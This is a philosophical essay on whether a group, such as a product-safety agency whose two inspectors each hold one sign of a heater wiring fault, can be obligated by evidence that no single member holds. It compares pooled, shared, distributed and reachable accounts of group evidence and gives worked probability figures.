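# Whether a group can be obligated by evidence that no single member holds

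## Groups, obligations and evidence

Moral philosophers ask what a person ought to do, and some ask the same about groups, such as companies, courts, or strangers at the scene of an accident. One problem arises when a group's members hold different pieces of information. Suppose that two inspectors work for an agency that can order dangerous products off the market. The first examines an electric heater and finds a faint scorch mark near the switch. Plenty of safe heaters have such marks, and nobody would recall a product over one. The second, in another town, reads a letter from a customer whose heater, the same model, has twice blown a fuse. Blown fuses are common too, so each inspector reasonably files the matter away. But the two signs together point to a dangerous wiring fault. Anyone who knew of both would have ample reason to order a recall, but nobody does.

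There are three plausible answers to whether the agency ought to recall the heater. The first is yes, because its staff together hold all the evidence a recall needs, and it seems a poor defence that the evidence was split between them. The second is no, because nobody at the agency has a good reason to start a recall, and an agency acts only through its people. The third, more deflationary answer is that each inspector ought to have passed the sign on or asked around, and that talk of what "the agency" ought to have done is just shorthand for this. If a house then burns down, it is not obvious that any of these answers settles whom its owner should blame.

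### Group agents and pluralities

Much depends on what kind of group holds the evidence. A *group agent* is a group organised well enough to form views, decide and act as one. In *Duties of Group Agents and Group Members*, the philosopher Collins identifies such a group by its procedure for making decisions rationally. The procedure takes in members' beliefs and desires, along with whatever the group has already settled. It turns these into decisions, keeps the decisions roughly consistent over time, and usually assigns roles that are together sufficient to carry them out. Because a vote or a deliberation works differently from one person's reasoning, a group agent such as an agency can form beliefs that none of its members holds. In the heater case, though, the agency's procedure has not produced the view that the heater is dangerous, because neither sign ever went into it.

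Collins also assumes that group agents can be *moral* agents. If the members can recognise moral reasons, they can design a procedure that gives weight to those reasons. The procedure need not do this infallibly, since no human being does.

A *plurality* is several agents who do not together form a group agent. *The Feasibility of Collectives' Actions* (Lawford-Smith 2012) contrasts the two with an example. Four friends who run a furniture removal company stumble on a staircase and drop a piano, which pins a small child. The four have a business agreement and a long habit of working together, and Lawford-Smith takes the company to have an obligation to lift the piano. Now suppose that the four panic and run, and four strangers come down the stairs. There are as many people to lift the piano as before, but the strangers have no way of making decisions as a group. For Lawford-Smith, they are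 not yet a collective that could have an obligation. It would still be good if somebody lifted the piano, and that may give each stranger a reason to help form such a collective.

A group agent can contain a plurality that is not itself an agent. *Collective culpable ignorance* (de Haan 2021) describes two scientists who belong to the same think-tank. The think-tank is plausibly a group agent, but the pair is not, because the two scientists have no decision procedure and no joint commitment of their own. Likewise, the two inspectors are a plurality within their agency, which is a group agent. "They should have recalled it" can therefore be a complaint about the agency or about the pair, and a good argument for one complaint may not support the other. If the inspectors were freelancers working for different shops, only the complaint about the pair would remain.

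### What the facts require and what the evidence requires

"Ought" is also ambiguous, even when applied to individuals. In an example adapted from de Haan, a doctor gives a patient the usual treatment, but the patient is allergic to it and dies. The doctor could not have known of the allergy, because a resident had failed to record it. Her *fact-relative* obligation, which depends on all the facts, known or not, was not to give the treatment. An *evidence-relative* obligation is what one ought to do given a stated body of evidence. Relative to the chart and everything else she had to go on, the doctor ought to have given the treatment.

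The terms "evidence-relative" and "belief-relative" come from Derek Parfit's *On What Matters*, which is discussed in *Not Knowing Everything That Matters*, an essay in The Philosophers' Magazine. Parfit calls an act wrong in the evidence-relative sense when it would be wrong, in the ordinary sense, if the agent believed what the available evidence gives decisive reason to believe and those beliefs were true. Whether an act is wrong in the belief-relative sense depends instead on what the agent actually believes, however unreasonable. Kiesewetter (2011), in *“Ought” and the Perspective of the Agent*, gives a good reason not to base obligation on belief: people could escape an obligation simply by failing to believe an inconvenient truth for which they had overwhelming evidence.

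Zimmerman argues in *Living with Uncertainty* that we must choose between the objective, subjective and evidence-based senses of "ought". In his example, a doctor called Jill can give her patient drug A, B or C. Drug A would in fact be best, Jill believes that B would be, and the evidence available to her favours C. She asks a well-informed friend what she ought to do. If the friend replies that objectively she ought to give A, subjectively B, and on the evidence C, that doesn't answer her question, because she can give only one drug and wants to know which.

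Zimmerman built this case on an earlier one by Frank Jackson, which shows why so many philosophers have come to think that obligation depends on the evidence. In Jackson's version, drug A will very probably relieve a patient's minor skin complaint without curing it. One of B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill can't tell which is which. If obligation depends on all the facts, she ought to give whichever drug is the cure. Yet the only responsible choice is A, even though Jill knows it is not the best option. Those who hold that obligation depends on the facts alone usually reply that Jill would be blameworthy if she gave B or C, but that this doesn't mean she ought to give A. Kiesewetter answers that this reply doesn't explain how Jill could be guided to the choice that everyone agrees is reasonable. That seems right, at least when the question is what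 to do now. The fact-relative sense of "ought" is still useful afterwards, when the dead patient's family say that the treatment was a mistake.

For the inspectors, the fact-relative question is easy. If the heater is dangerous, the agency ought, given all the facts, to recall it, even if neither inspector had noticed anything. An obligation that arises *because of* evidence scattered among the members has to be evidence-relative. Much of the work on collective obligation does not address obligations of this kind. Dietz (2016), in *What We Together Ought to Do*, asks what groups have reason to do given the facts of their situation and says he will mostly leave ignorance aside. Schwenkenbecher, by contrast, holds in *The Possibility of Collective Moral Obligations* that what people together ought to do depends on the evidence they could obtain if they were conscientious.

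### Whose evidence?

The phrase "relative to the evidence" causes little trouble with one doctor, though it still needs some care. The Philosophers' Magazine essay distinguishes what someone ought to do given the evidence available from what she ought to do given the evidence available *to her*. In *Perspectivism and the Argument from Guidance*, the agent's perspective may consist of the evidence she has, her justified beliefs, what she knows or what she is in a position to know. But for a single person, these usually differ little.

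In a group they can differ widely. On either inspector's evidence alone, there should be no recall. The same holds on the evidence they share, since neither sign is known to both. On their combined evidence, there should be a recall. If what counts is the evidence the agency could have assembled in time and at a reasonable cost, the verdict depends on its filing system. An agency with a searchable database ought to recall the heater, while one with two filing cabinets in two towns perhaps need not, even though the inspectors and the heater are the same. So no one can assess the claim that the agency ought, relative to the evidence, to recall the heater without knowing which evidence is meant.

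In *Reasons, Coherence, and Group Rationality*, Hedden argues that what a group ought to believe depends on the group's own evidence, not on its members' beliefs. He therefore rejects asking the members what they think and treating the result as the group's view. On his account, even if both inspectors would call the heater safe, that wouldn't settle whether the group ought to believe it is. This leaves open what the group's own evidence includes, and there are rival theories about that.

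Counting too much information also causes problems. Kiesewetter points out that the trouble with fact-relative obligation returns whenever obligation depends on information the agent lacks, even if that information falls well short of all the facts. Suppose Jill knows that somebody knows whether B or C is the cure, but she cannot reach this person. If her obligation depended on what that stranger knows, she would have to conclude that she ought not to give the safe drug, A, and she would again be gambling with her patient's life. Now suppose the stranger walks into the surgery and can tell her. The stranger would naturally say, "You ought to give C." Kiesewetter thinks evidence-relative views face a serious challenge in explaining how this can be good advice when Jill's own evidence, until that moment, favoured A.

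Colleagues fall awkwardly between these two cases. The second inspector is not an unreachable stranger, and has not walked into the room either.

### Obligation, blame and excuse

Suppose that the agency does nothing and a house burns down. One can ask whether the agency ought to have recalled the heater, whether it is to blame for not doing so, and whether its ignorance excuses it. The answers can differ even for an individual, who may not be to blame for failing to act as they ought. Dietz mentions someone who has strong reasons not to do something but cannot fairly be blamed for doing it, because the temptation is so hard to resist.

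Ignorance is a less straightforward excuse, because whether it excuses someone depends on why they didn't know. De Haan's doctor is excused when she doesn't know about the allergy because the resident failed to record it. But suppose the allergy is on the chart and she misreads it. She is just as ignorant and the patient still dies, but she has no excuse because her ignorance is her own fault. Philosophers call this *culpable ignorance*.

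Ignorance can excuse a failure to meet an obligation, or it can mean that there was no such obligation, and the two are often confused. If obligation is fact-relative, the doctor with the incomplete chart did something wrong but has an excuse. If obligation is evidence-relative, she did what she ought to have done and needs no excuse. The same holds for the agency. Someone who says "but nobody there knew" may be conceding that the agency had an obligation and asking for leniency, or may be denying that it had one. These defences call for different replies.

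Suppose somebody must be to blame for a fire, but nobody in particular seems to be. Concluding that the group must have failed in its duty requires the assumption that a group is to blame only if it has broken a duty of its own. De Haan rejects this assumption in *On the Relation Between Collective Responsibility and Collective Duties* (2020), arguing that a plurality can be collectively responsible for something without having violated any collective duty. If so, one could blame the two inspectors together for the fire and still hold that they never had a duty, as a pair, to recall anything. One also cannot safely infer a group's innocence from the innocence of its members, since Lawford-Smith holds that a group can be to blame for failing in its obligation when no member is.

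### Two principles

Much of what one can say about such cases depends on two principles that De Haan states. The *agency principle* is that only moral agents can have moral duties. The *ability principle* is that one can have a duty to do something only if one is able to do it ("ought" implies "can").

The agency principle sounds like common sense, and in a later article de Haan calls it foundational to ethical theory. In *Abilities and Obligations*, Collins argues for a closely related principle, that only something able to make decisions can have an obligation. People address demands and orders to adults and corporations but not to volcanoes, because a demand presupposes somebody who can decide whether to comply. A group that is not an agent makes no decisions. Even if every human being resolved to halt climate change, each would control only their own resolution, and humanity would not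 have made a further decision. So humanity has no obligation to halt climate change, though it may well be able to. The argument is strongest for groups of that size, which nobody takes for agents. Collins grants that it is hard to say when a handful of people at the scene of an accident have begun to act as a single agent.

Others think the agency principle has unacceptable implications. Schwenkenbecher describes ten passers-by who find a motorcyclist trapped under a burning car. None of them can lift the car alone, so by the ability principle none of them has a duty to free him. They are not a group agent, so by the agency principle the ten together have no such duty either, though each may have a duty to help. Lawford-Smith accepts that nobody has a duty to free him. Schwenkenbecher thinks the ten do have this duty jointly, much as two people play a duet, with no extra entity that bears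 it. Wringe, in *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection*, goes further and denies that a group must be an agent to have obligations. Blomberg and Petersson, in *Team reasoning and collective moral obligation*, instead require each member to be able to see the situation from the group's point of view. This dispute can be set aside as long as the inspectors work for the agency, because there is then a group agent that can have the duty, but if they are freelancers, whether they can have a duty as a group depends on how the dispute is resolved.

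The ability principle poses a difficulty in both versions, because it is unclear what a group is able to do when its members do not know what they could do together. Collins describes a case very similar to the inspectors', in which two journalists, Anna and Berta, work independently and each knows a different scandalous fact about the government. If both facts came out, the government would fall. Collins says that the two together are able to bring it down, because each can play a part in a pattern of behaviour that would reliably do so, and neither needs to think of her actions as a contribution to anything. By this standard the inspectors are able to bring about a recall, since each can write a note to the other.

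Schwenkenbecher has a stricter account, on which people have a joint ability only if they can do their parts with a view to combining them. The people who lived through the industrial revolution could have burned less coal, but on this view they were not jointly able to prevent global warming, because they did not know about the harm and so could not have intended to help prevent it. Each inspector knows somewhat more than they did, namely that there are other inspectors and that small signs sometimes add up. But neither suspects that there is anything to combine in this case, so on the stricter account it is doubtful that the pair could have brought about the recall. Their ignorance would then remove the obligation along with the ability, rather than merely excuse them for not meeting it. This is an uncomfortable result, since a group could escape obligations by making sure that its members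 never talk to one another. Schwenkenbecher recognizes the difficulty and asks, but does not answer, whether people might be culpable for lacking the ability in the first place.

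## When information held by different members counts as the group's evidence

In the heater case, the agency's two inspectors each have one sign of a wiring fault in their files. Whether the agency itself has evidence of the fault depends on how a group's evidence relates to its members' evidence, which philosophers disagree about.

### Pooled and shared evidence

The simplest accounts treat a group's evidence as a function of its members' evidence. The philosopher Jessica Brown (2023), in *Group belief and direction of fit*, distinguishes two. On the *pooled* account, a group's evidence is whatever at least one member has as evidence. On the *shared* account, it is only what most members have. Brown finds it too demanding to count only what every member has. A government can surely have evidence that unemployment is falling even if one minister hasn't read the briefing.

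On the pooling view, the agency's evidence includes both the scorch mark and the blown fuses. The sharing view excludes them because it counts only what most members hold, and in a group of two, most means both. The inspectors share only general background, such as the fact that many safe heaters have scorch marks.

Suppose, for illustration, that one heater model in a thousand has the wiring fault, and that each sign is thirty times as likely to appear if the model has the fault as if it doesn't, whether or not the other sign appears. The evidence that all the members share includes neither sign, so on that evidence the chance of a fault is still one in a thousand. An inspector who knows of one sign should put the chance at about 3 per cent, and someone who knows of both should put it at about 47 per cent, which is ample reason to recall a product that can burn houses down.

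Averaging the inspectors' opinions wouldn't help, since both say 3 per cent and the average would be the same. Hedden uses this kind of case to reject the seemingly undeniable principle that if all the members give something the same probability, the group should too. The members may have reached the same figure for different reasons, and those reasons may together support a different one. He thinks a group should instead start from probabilities that are reasonable before any evidence, then update them on its total evidence. This seems right, but the agency can't get an answer this way until somebody settles whether its total evidence includes the two signs.

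The shared account leaves out whatever only a few people know, but shared evidence can still support a conclusion that nobody in the group is able to draw. Brown imagines ten detectives investigating a murder at a railway station. All ten know that a local criminal, Bill, has confessed and that his fingerprints were on the victim's wallet. Five further facts, about the time of the murder, Bill's movements and the trains that morning, together show that he couldn't have got there in time. A different pair of detectives is unaware of each fact, so eight know each one but nobody knows all five. On the shared account, all five facts are part of the team's evidence, which therefore clears Bill, even though each detective's own evidence supports his guilt. The inspectors' predicament can therefore arise for shared evidence too, if the group is big enough.

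### Distributed knowledge

Epistemic logic, the branch of logic that deals with knowledge, has a precise version of the idea that a group knows whatever its members could work out by combining what they know. It describes a person's knowledge by listing the possibilities that the person cannot rule out. Let Rᵢ(w) be the set of possibilities that member i cannot rule out when w is how things really are. Member i knows that φ if φ is true in every possibility in Rᵢ(w). A group has *distributed knowledge* that φ if φ is true in every possibility that no member can rule out:

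G has distributed knowledge that φ at w if and only if φ is true at every v that belongs to Rᵢ(w) for every member i of G.

The intersection of the members' sets contains only the possibilities that no member has ruled out. It is usually smaller than any one member's set, so more propositions are true in every possibility it contains.

Suppose one member knows p and nothing else relevant, while another knows only that p implies q. There are four possibilities.

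| Possibility | Open to the member who knows p | Open to the member who knows that p implies q | Open to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| p and q both true | yes | yes | yes |
| p true, q false | yes | no | no |
| p false, q true | no | yes | no |
| p and q both false | no | yes | no |

Neither member knows q. For all the first can tell, p might be true and q false, and for all the second can tell, both might be false. But q is true in the only possibility that neither member can rule out, so q is distributed knowledge in this group.

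Hedden has an example with the same structure. Someone draws an object from an urn that contains black cubes, white cubes, black balls and white balls in equal numbers. If two people both learn that the object is black, each should think it 50 per cent likely to be a black cube, and so should the pair. If instead one learns that it is black and the other learns that it is a cube, each should still think it 50 per cent likely to be a black cube, but their pooled evidence makes this certain.

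In the heater case, the two inspectors have distributed knowledge that the model has left a scorch mark and blown two fuses. They don't have distributed knowledge that it is dangerous, because a safe heater might have done both, and on the figures above this one is still slightly more likely to be safe than not. Distributed knowledge includes only what follows with certainty from what the members know, and few recalls rest on certainty. Pooled evidence is the more useful notion for recall decisions, since it can make a conclusion probable without proving it.

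The definition of distributed knowledge also does not require members to be able to communicate. Two people on different continents who have never heard of each other have distributed knowledge of many things. The definition covers whatever follows from their combined information, even if nobody could combine it.

### What the agency itself knows

Other philosophers deny that a group's evidence depends only on its members' evidence. Hedden does not commit to any account, but he is most sympathetic to what he calls a *structural* one, on which a group's evidence depends partly on how the group is organised. In the version he sketches, a group's evidence is what the group itself knows. Knowledge requires belief, and what a group believes depends partly on how it is disposed to behave. Those dispositions depend on what the group does with its members' information, for instance whether it votes,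 talks things over or leaves the decision to a boss.

If the first inspector's note lies in a drawer that nobody opens, the agency probably doesn't know about the scorch mark, because it would behave in much the same way without the note. But if officials consult both inspectors' files whenever anyone asks about a model, the agency relies on both files and may well know of each sign, even though nobody has ever considered the two together. In that case its evidence supports a recall, just as on the pooled account. The heater story leaves out how the agency uses the files, so we can't tell whether its evidence supports a recall on a structural account.

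Brown defends a view of this type in *Group evidence* (2022). Her book *Groups as epistemic and moral agents* (2024) extends it to group belief, group knowledge and a group's blameless ignorance. She holds that a group can have a feature, such as a belief or a piece of evidence, that none of its members has, and can lack one that all of them have. On her *functionalist* view, a state is a belief because of its typical causes and effects. For example, evidence of rain tends to produce the belief that it is raining, and that belief tends to make people bring in the washing. A group can be in a state with such causes and effects even if none of its members is.

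Brown (2022), in *Group Belief for a Reason*, describes a company whose production process is safe only under a complicated condition. Several employees each enter part of the relevant information into an automated system, which combines the parts, finds that the condition holds and instructs a worker called Jones to start the process. Jones needs to know only that she has received the instruction. Brown concludes that the company knows the process is safe, although nobody who works there does. *Epistemic Structure in Non-Summative Social Knowledge* (2022) defends a similar view, on which a group knows something when its arrangements for handling information work as its practical purposes require. Those arrangements can include devices as well as people. If the product-safety agency had a system like the company's, it would know about the two signs even if its inspectors knew no more than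 they do now.

Structural accounts are less useful if the inspectors are freelancers, because there is then no agency, and no group organised well enough to know anything in this sense. The pooled evidence is still the same, because one can pool the evidence of any collection of people. So anyone who thinks that the two freelancers had evidence of the fault as a pair must have something like pooled evidence in mind.

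If a group's evidence depends on what the group does with information, the group may also be able to get rid of evidence it dislikes. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey, in an essay for The Philosophers' Magazine, raises this objection to the view that a group's reasons are whatever its members jointly accept as its reasons. She imagines a tobacco company whose members all know how dangerous smoking is and privately think this is a reason to print warnings on the packets. Because of the money at stake, none of them would accept it as the company's reason. On the joint-acceptance view, the company then has no such reason, and it might even be justified in believing that smoking is harmless. Lackey thinks this is absurd, because a group is constrained by the evidence its members have and cannot choose which of it counts. The objection has less force against functionalists, who don't think members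 can simply decide what the group believes. But on a structural account, if the product-safety agency kept its inspectors' files apart because recalls are expensive, it would have less evidence than a more conscientious agency would.

### Brown's objections to pooling

Pooled evidence avoids this problem, since no filing policy can change what the inspectors have seen. But Brown thinks pooling gives groups evidence far too easily, and she has three objections.

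One problem with pooling is that it can give a group contradictory evidence. If evidence can be false, one member's evidence may include p while another's includes not-p, and the pool then contains both. Hedden avoids this problem because he holds that only truths can be evidence, and truths never contradict one another. Distributed knowledge avoids it for the same reason. Nobody can know something false, so every member's knowledge leaves open the way things actually are.

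Even if a group's evidence included only what most members believe, it could still be inconsistent. Suppose that one member accepts P and rejects Q, a second rejects P and accepts Q, and a third accepts both. Most of them accept P, most accept Q, and most deny that P and Q are both true. Hedden concludes that a group's evidence cannot be whatever the majority believes. A drawback of his own solution is that a group may be unable to tell what its evidence is. If a third inspector reports that the scorch mark came from a dropped cigarette, the agency can't determine which reports belong to its evidence without finding out which of them are true.

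Brown also objects that pooling counts members' secrets as the group's evidence. Suppose a lecturer has just signed a contract to move to another university and hasn't told anyone. The contract is part of her evidence, but it seems wrong to say that it is part of her department's. In *Group Belief for a Reason* Brown raises the same doubt about evidence that has nothing to do with the group's interests. These examples are persuasive, but they don't apply well to the inspectors. The lecturer learned of her contract as a private person, and nobody had asked her to find anything out. The first inspector saw the scorch mark because the agency pays him to look at heaters. The objection shows that a group's evidence doesn't include *all* of its members' evidence. One could accept this and still count what members learn in doing the group's work.

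In an intermediate case, everyone in a department expects Dr X to be its next chair, because it is her turn and she would be good at the job. The head of the university then tells her privately that she will get a different role. On the pooled account, the department now has evidence that she won't be chair, though nobody else's evidence has changed and everyone else still expects her to take over. The news does concern the department's business. Brown uses the case to show how easily a group's beliefs can differ from what its pooled evidence supports, even when that evidence is simple and there is very little of it.

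Her remaining objection does apply to the inspectors. It rests on the widely held principle that something is part of one's evidence only if one stands in the right relation to it, such as knowing it or justifiably believing it. If a guest at a wedding buffet has no idea that some of the sandwiches carry salmonella, that isn't part of the guest's evidence. Similarly, the agency doesn't necessarily know about the scorch mark just because one inspector does. Even philosophers who think that a group's knowledge depends directly on its members' knowledge usually require that most of the members know. So if evidence is what one knows, the scorch mark is evidence for the inspector but not for the agency.

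Brown rejects the natural response that the agency is at least *in a position to know* about the mark, since it need only ask. As philosophers normally use the phrase, people are in a position to know what they can learn from evidence they already have. This excludes what they could find out by asking someone else, and an agency that questions its inspectors is doing just that, because it is gathering testimony.

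An agency's inspectors may not be to it as other people are to an individual, however. Consulting its own staff may be more like trying to remember where one left one's keys, which doesn't involve taking testimony from anyone. Brown mentions a suggestion by Lara Buchak and Philip Pettit that a group receives evidence through its members much as an individual receives it through the senses. Whether members are more like other people or like an individual's own faculties probably depends on the agency. Files that turn up whenever an official searches for a model by name work rather like a memory, but a letter in a drawer in another town is harder to describe that way.

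### Lackey and Silva on justified belief

Even if pooled evidence isn't the group's own, it might still affect what the group may reasonably believe. It does on Lackey's account of justified group belief, which Simion (2022) summarizes in *Review of 'The Epistemology of Groups', Jennifer Lackey*. The account has two conditions. First, a significant percentage of the group's *operative* members, those who have a say in what the group thinks, must justifiably believe the proposition, and their grounds must be coherent when combined. Second, if the members disclosed all their relevant evidence and deliberated about it rationally, as their duties require, this must not bring out further evidence that, added to those grounds, would make the proposition insufficiently probable.

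Lackey explains in The Philosophers' Magazine why the grounds must cohere. Ninety-nine prison guards all justifiably believe that an inmate is planning an escape. Thirty-three believe it because they think only Alan is, thirty-three because they think only Bart is, and thirty-three because they think only Chris is. Everyone knows there are no other candidates. For each of the three inmates, sixty-six guards justifiably believe that he is *not* planning an escape. So if the group justifiably believes whatever most of its members justifiably believe, it is justified in believing both that somebody is planning an escape and that nobody is.

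The reason for the second condition is a case, recounted by Brown, in which a painting is missing and each of a hundred museum guards justifiably believes that the thief was a man. Twenty believe it because they think he came out of the men's bathroom, twenty because he had a goatee, twenty because someone greeted him as "Sir", twenty because of his baritone voice, and twenty because they think his name is William. These grounds are consistent with each other, but each set of twenty also has information that undermines another set's grounds. For example, the guards who rely on the bathroom have evidence that the goatee was fake, and those who rely on the goatee have evidence that it was a family bathroom. If all hundred told each other everything, they would have no reason left to think that the thief was a man. Lackey concludes that the group was never justified in believing it.

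On Lackey's account, the agency can't be justified in believing that the heater is dangerous, because nobody there believes it. But suppose that the agency lists the model as safe because both inspectors think it is. Each inspector is justified and their grounds don't clash, so the agency meets the first condition. It fails the second, because a frank conversation between the inspectors would bring out both signs and leave the heater's safety in serious doubt. So the agency is not justified in believing that the heater is safe. Evidence that only one member holds can thus deprive a group of justification, even though it can't give the group a justified belief in the opposite conclusion. This is weaker than saying that the agency has evidence for a recall.

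Brown doubts that Lackey is entitled to the second condition. The obvious defence is that a group's evidence is just its members' combined evidence. But Lackey rejects the parallel claim about knowledge, which some courts have adopted, so she can hardly rely on the claim about evidence. Another defence is that the members are the source of the group's belief, and a belief cannot be better supported than its source. Brown replies that this fails for ordinary testimony, as one of Lackey's own cases shows. Millicent sees something perfectly well but has misleading evidence that her eyesight is unreliable. She tells Bradley what she saw without mentioning the doubts about her eyes. Bradley has excellent reason to trust her, and he ends up with a justified belief although Millicent lacks one.

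Brown tentatively offers an alternative. If groups learn from their members as Bradley learns from Millicent, a group's belief might be justified as long as its members report reliably, the group handles their reports reliably, and the group itself has no contrary evidence. On this view, the museum may be justified in thinking the thief was a man, and the agency in thinking the heater is safe.

The analogy with Bradley is weakest in the cases that matter most here. Bradley doesn't employ Millicent and has made no arrangements to find out what she knows, whereas the agency employs its inspectors so that signs of danger will reach it. If the agency asks them only whether they think a heater is safe, and never what they have noticed, it has chosen a poor way of listening to them. Brown could reply that such an agency is unjustified because it doesn't handle reports reliably. But then the scattered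 evidence does matter, because an agency that handled reports better would have picked it up.

Kang (2026) argues that Lackey's position is inconsistent. Lackey holds that a group believes something only if a significant percentage of its operative members believe it, yet in some cases she counts evidence that only a minority holds as the group's evidence. These claims conflict under Brown's principle that one's evidence can include only what one takes to be true.

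A footnote in *Justified Group Belief Is Evidentially Responsible Group Belief* (Silva 2017) suggests how Lackey might answer the objection from Brown's principle. When an expert tells a layman that there is conclusive evidence for some claim in physics, the evidence affects what the layman may reasonably believe. But he doesn't thereby *have* the evidence, which he might not even understand. Likewise, what the members know might affect what the group may believe without being the group's own evidence. If so, Brown's principle rules out saying that the agency has the scattered evidence, but not that the evidence matters to the agency.

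Silva's own account is simpler than Lackey's. A group is justified in believing something on the basis of certain evidence if and only if it meets two conditions. First, the evidence must be a sufficient reason for the belief, and must remain one given the total evidence held by "enough" of the operative members. Second, the group must be *responsible* in believing it on that basis, which requires that enough operative members have fulfilled the duties of inquiry that come with their roles and that the group has reasoned properly from the evidence. Silva describes three detectives who stop investigating after ten minutes, convinced that someone has stolen a painting. Five more minutes would have shown them that the curator had moved it for an exhibition. The team isn't justified, because although everything they found supports their conclusion, they should have found out more.

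Unlike Lackey, Silva doesn't require any member to hold a justified belief. He imagines a jury in which each juror is privately convinced that the defendant is guilty because a tea-leaf reading indicated that the evidence was strong. The jurors know that tea leaves don't belong in a courtroom, so they deliberate only about the motive, the threats, the eyewitnesses and the fingerprints, and they reach a guilty verdict on those grounds. Silva thinks the jury is justified in its verdict, although no juror is justified in believing that the defendant is guilty. This is quite plausible, and one more reason to doubt that we can tell whether a group is justified by looking at its members' opinions.

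In the case of the two inspectors, much depends on how many members count as "enough", because only one of them holds each sign. Silva says that one operative member may sometimes suffice, perhaps if that member is the leader, while other groups may need more. He leaves the threshold vague because he thinks it varies with the group and with what its members are there to do. The requirement of responsibility may settle the matter anyway. If the inspectors' job includes logging every sign of a fault and they didn't do it, the agency isn't justified in calling the heater safe, however many members it takes to make something part of the total evidence. But then we have to know what the inspectors were supposed to do before we can tell whether the agency is justified, so anyone who hopes to derive the inspectors' duties from the agency's evidence risks arguing in a circle.

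Schwengerer, in *An Anchored Joint Acceptance Account of Group Justification*, also uses evidence that a group should have had. On his account, a group's belief is never better justified than it would be if the group had that evidence. This is meant to deal with Lackey's tobacco company, which can refuse to accept the studies on smoking but can't change the fact that it should take them into account. It is hard to say what evidence a group should have had. In earlier work, Schwengerer proposed imagining a single person with all of the group's resources and asking what evidence we would expect that person to have. He now thinks that this was underdeveloped at best, and he looks instead to the group's social position and its members' beliefs. The inspectors show what was wrong with the earlier idea. A single person with both sets of files would notice both signs, but only because imagining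 one person removes the gap between the two inspectors that caused the problem.

### Evidence within reach

Pooled evidence seems to include too much, and what the agency itself knows may include too little. One might therefore use something in between: a group's *reachable evidence*, the part of its pooled evidence that it could bring together in time with reasonable effort and expense. The heater signs are reachable for an agency with a searchable database, and also for one whose inspectors have lunch together every Friday. They are not reachable if the second inspector is at sea until after the fire.

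Simion defends an account, due mainly to Alexander Bird, on which a scientific community can know something that no scientist knows, as long as the information is accessible to its members and plays the right role in the community. Lackey objects that groups act only through individuals, and no individual can properly act on something that nobody knows. Simion replies with the example of a ship coming into port. Each crew member tracks a different landmark and records its location, and a system works out the ship's position and course from all the entries. The crew as a whole knows that the ship is heading north at 12 miles an hour, though no member does, and the ship gets safely into port.

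This is a good reply to Lackey, but it doesn't show that accessible information is enough. On the ship, something combines the crew's observations and the result steers the ship, whereas nothing combines the inspectors' observations. As Lackey says, if nobody at the agency has put the signs together, nobody could properly sign the recall order; someone would first have to ask a colleague a question.

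Among Brown's objections, reachable evidence deals best with the one about secrets. The department can't find out about the lecturer's new contract if she isn't willing to talk about it. But it could ask all its staff whether they are planning to leave, which would take only an email. To keep her secret out of the department's evidence, we have to count the intrusion on people's privacy as a cost, and sometimes as an unreasonable one. This is sensible, but it means that "cost" covers more than time and money.

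Contradictions are still possible, because a group may be able to reach one member who believes p and another who believes not-p. One could follow Hedden and count only truths, or one could say that the group would gather its members' *reports*. There is no contradiction in one inspector saying the mark came from a fault and another saying it came from a cigarette. The group would then have to decide how far to trust each of them, as any investigator does.

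Brown's point about knowledge still applies to reachable evidence. Until someone asks, the agency does not know about the two signs, however easy it would be to ask. A defender of reachable evidence should concede this and stop saying that the agency *has* the evidence. She can still say, following Silva's footnote, that evidence within a group's reach may bear on what the group ought to believe or do even though the group doesn't yet possess it. This weaker claim needs its own argument, but it fits the heater case better than the alternatives do. It seems false that the agency had evidence of a dangerous fault, and also misleading to say only that it had none.

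The phrase "reasonable cost" doesn't settle how far a group must search. Silva similarly objects that Lackey's second condition doesn't specify how long members should deliberate. Some evidence might emerge only after months or years, and it is hard to believe that a group's present justification always depends on it. Any general limit of weeks, days or hours would seem arbitrary. Silva allows that context might set a principled limit, but thinks Lackey should explain how. Reachable evidence needs a similar explanation. An agency that must decide by Friday can reach less evidence than one that has a year, and it is reasonable to search harder when lives are at stake than when the worst outcome is an underheated room. But the search would itself help reveal how much is at stake with this heater.

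The effort needed to bring the signs together is realistically that of a general practice that would have caught this pair and others like it, such as keeping a database sorted by model. After the fire, it seems the agency could have connected the signs with one phone call, but before the fire nobody knew which call to make. If the agency's inspectors note ten thousand minor oddities a year, there are almost fifty million pairs of oddities, nearly all of them meaningless and far too many to compare by hand. A database would take far more work than a phone call and far less than fifty million comparisons. Whether that work is reasonable depends on how many other dangerous products the database would catch, not on this heater in particular.

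Finally, one has to decide which features of the group to hold fixed. The agency with two filing cabinets in two towns may be unable to bring the signs together this week, but someone chose that filing arrangement. If one takes the existing arrangements as given, the agency can shrink its reachable evidence by organising itself badly, and Lackey's complaint about the tobacco company applies here too. If one doesn't, one has to say how well organised the agency should have been, and its reachable evidence becomes the evidence it *should* have been able to reach. Culpable ignorance would then be part of the account of the agency's evidence before anyone had asked whether the agency was to blame for the fire.

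## Which evidence determines what the group ought to do

How much effort the agency should put into pooling its inspectors' evidence depends on how much it is likely to gain. With a few invented figures, we can work this out and compare the rival answers to whether the agency ought to recall the heater.

### The inspectors' case in numbers

Suppose that one heater model in a hundred is dangerous. A recall means a loss of 10 units, and leaving a dangerous model on sale means a loss of 100. If a recall prevents all of that second loss, it is worth ordering whenever the chance of danger is above 10 per cent. Each inspector looks for a different sign, which appears with probability 0.5 on a dangerous model and 0.1 on a safe one. Among dangerous models, and also among safe ones, the presence of one sign does not change the probability of the other. These signs are weaker evidence than the thirty-to-one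 signs in the earlier illustration.

Out of 10,000 models, 100 are dangerous and 9,900 are safe. The first inspector finds his sign on 50 of the dangerous models and 990 of the safe ones. When he finds it, the chance of danger is 50 in 1,040, or 4.8 per cent, so he is right not to order a recall. The same is true of the second inspector and her sign. But both signs appear on 25 dangerous models and 99 safe ones, so when both are present the chance of danger is 25 in 124, or 20.2 per cent. In that case the agency's expected loss without a recall is 20.16, and a recall saves it 10.16 on average.

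Even with both signs, the heater is safe about four times out of five, so most of the recalls the agency ought to order on this evidence will turn out to be unnecessary. If only one of the two signs is present, the chance of danger is 25 in 916, or 2.7 per cent. An inspector who has found nothing therefore has no reason to contact the other, because nothing in the other inspector's file could justify a recall.

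### What a message is worth

Suppose the first inspector has found a scorch mark and wonders whether to write to the second. His letter will make a difference only if she has found her sign too, in which case she will order a recall, saving 10.16 on average. She finds her sign on 124 of the 1,040 models on which he finds his, so the chance that his letter will lead to a recall is 11.9 per cent. His expected gain from writing is therefore 1.21, so he should write if a letter costs 0.5 but not if it costs 2.

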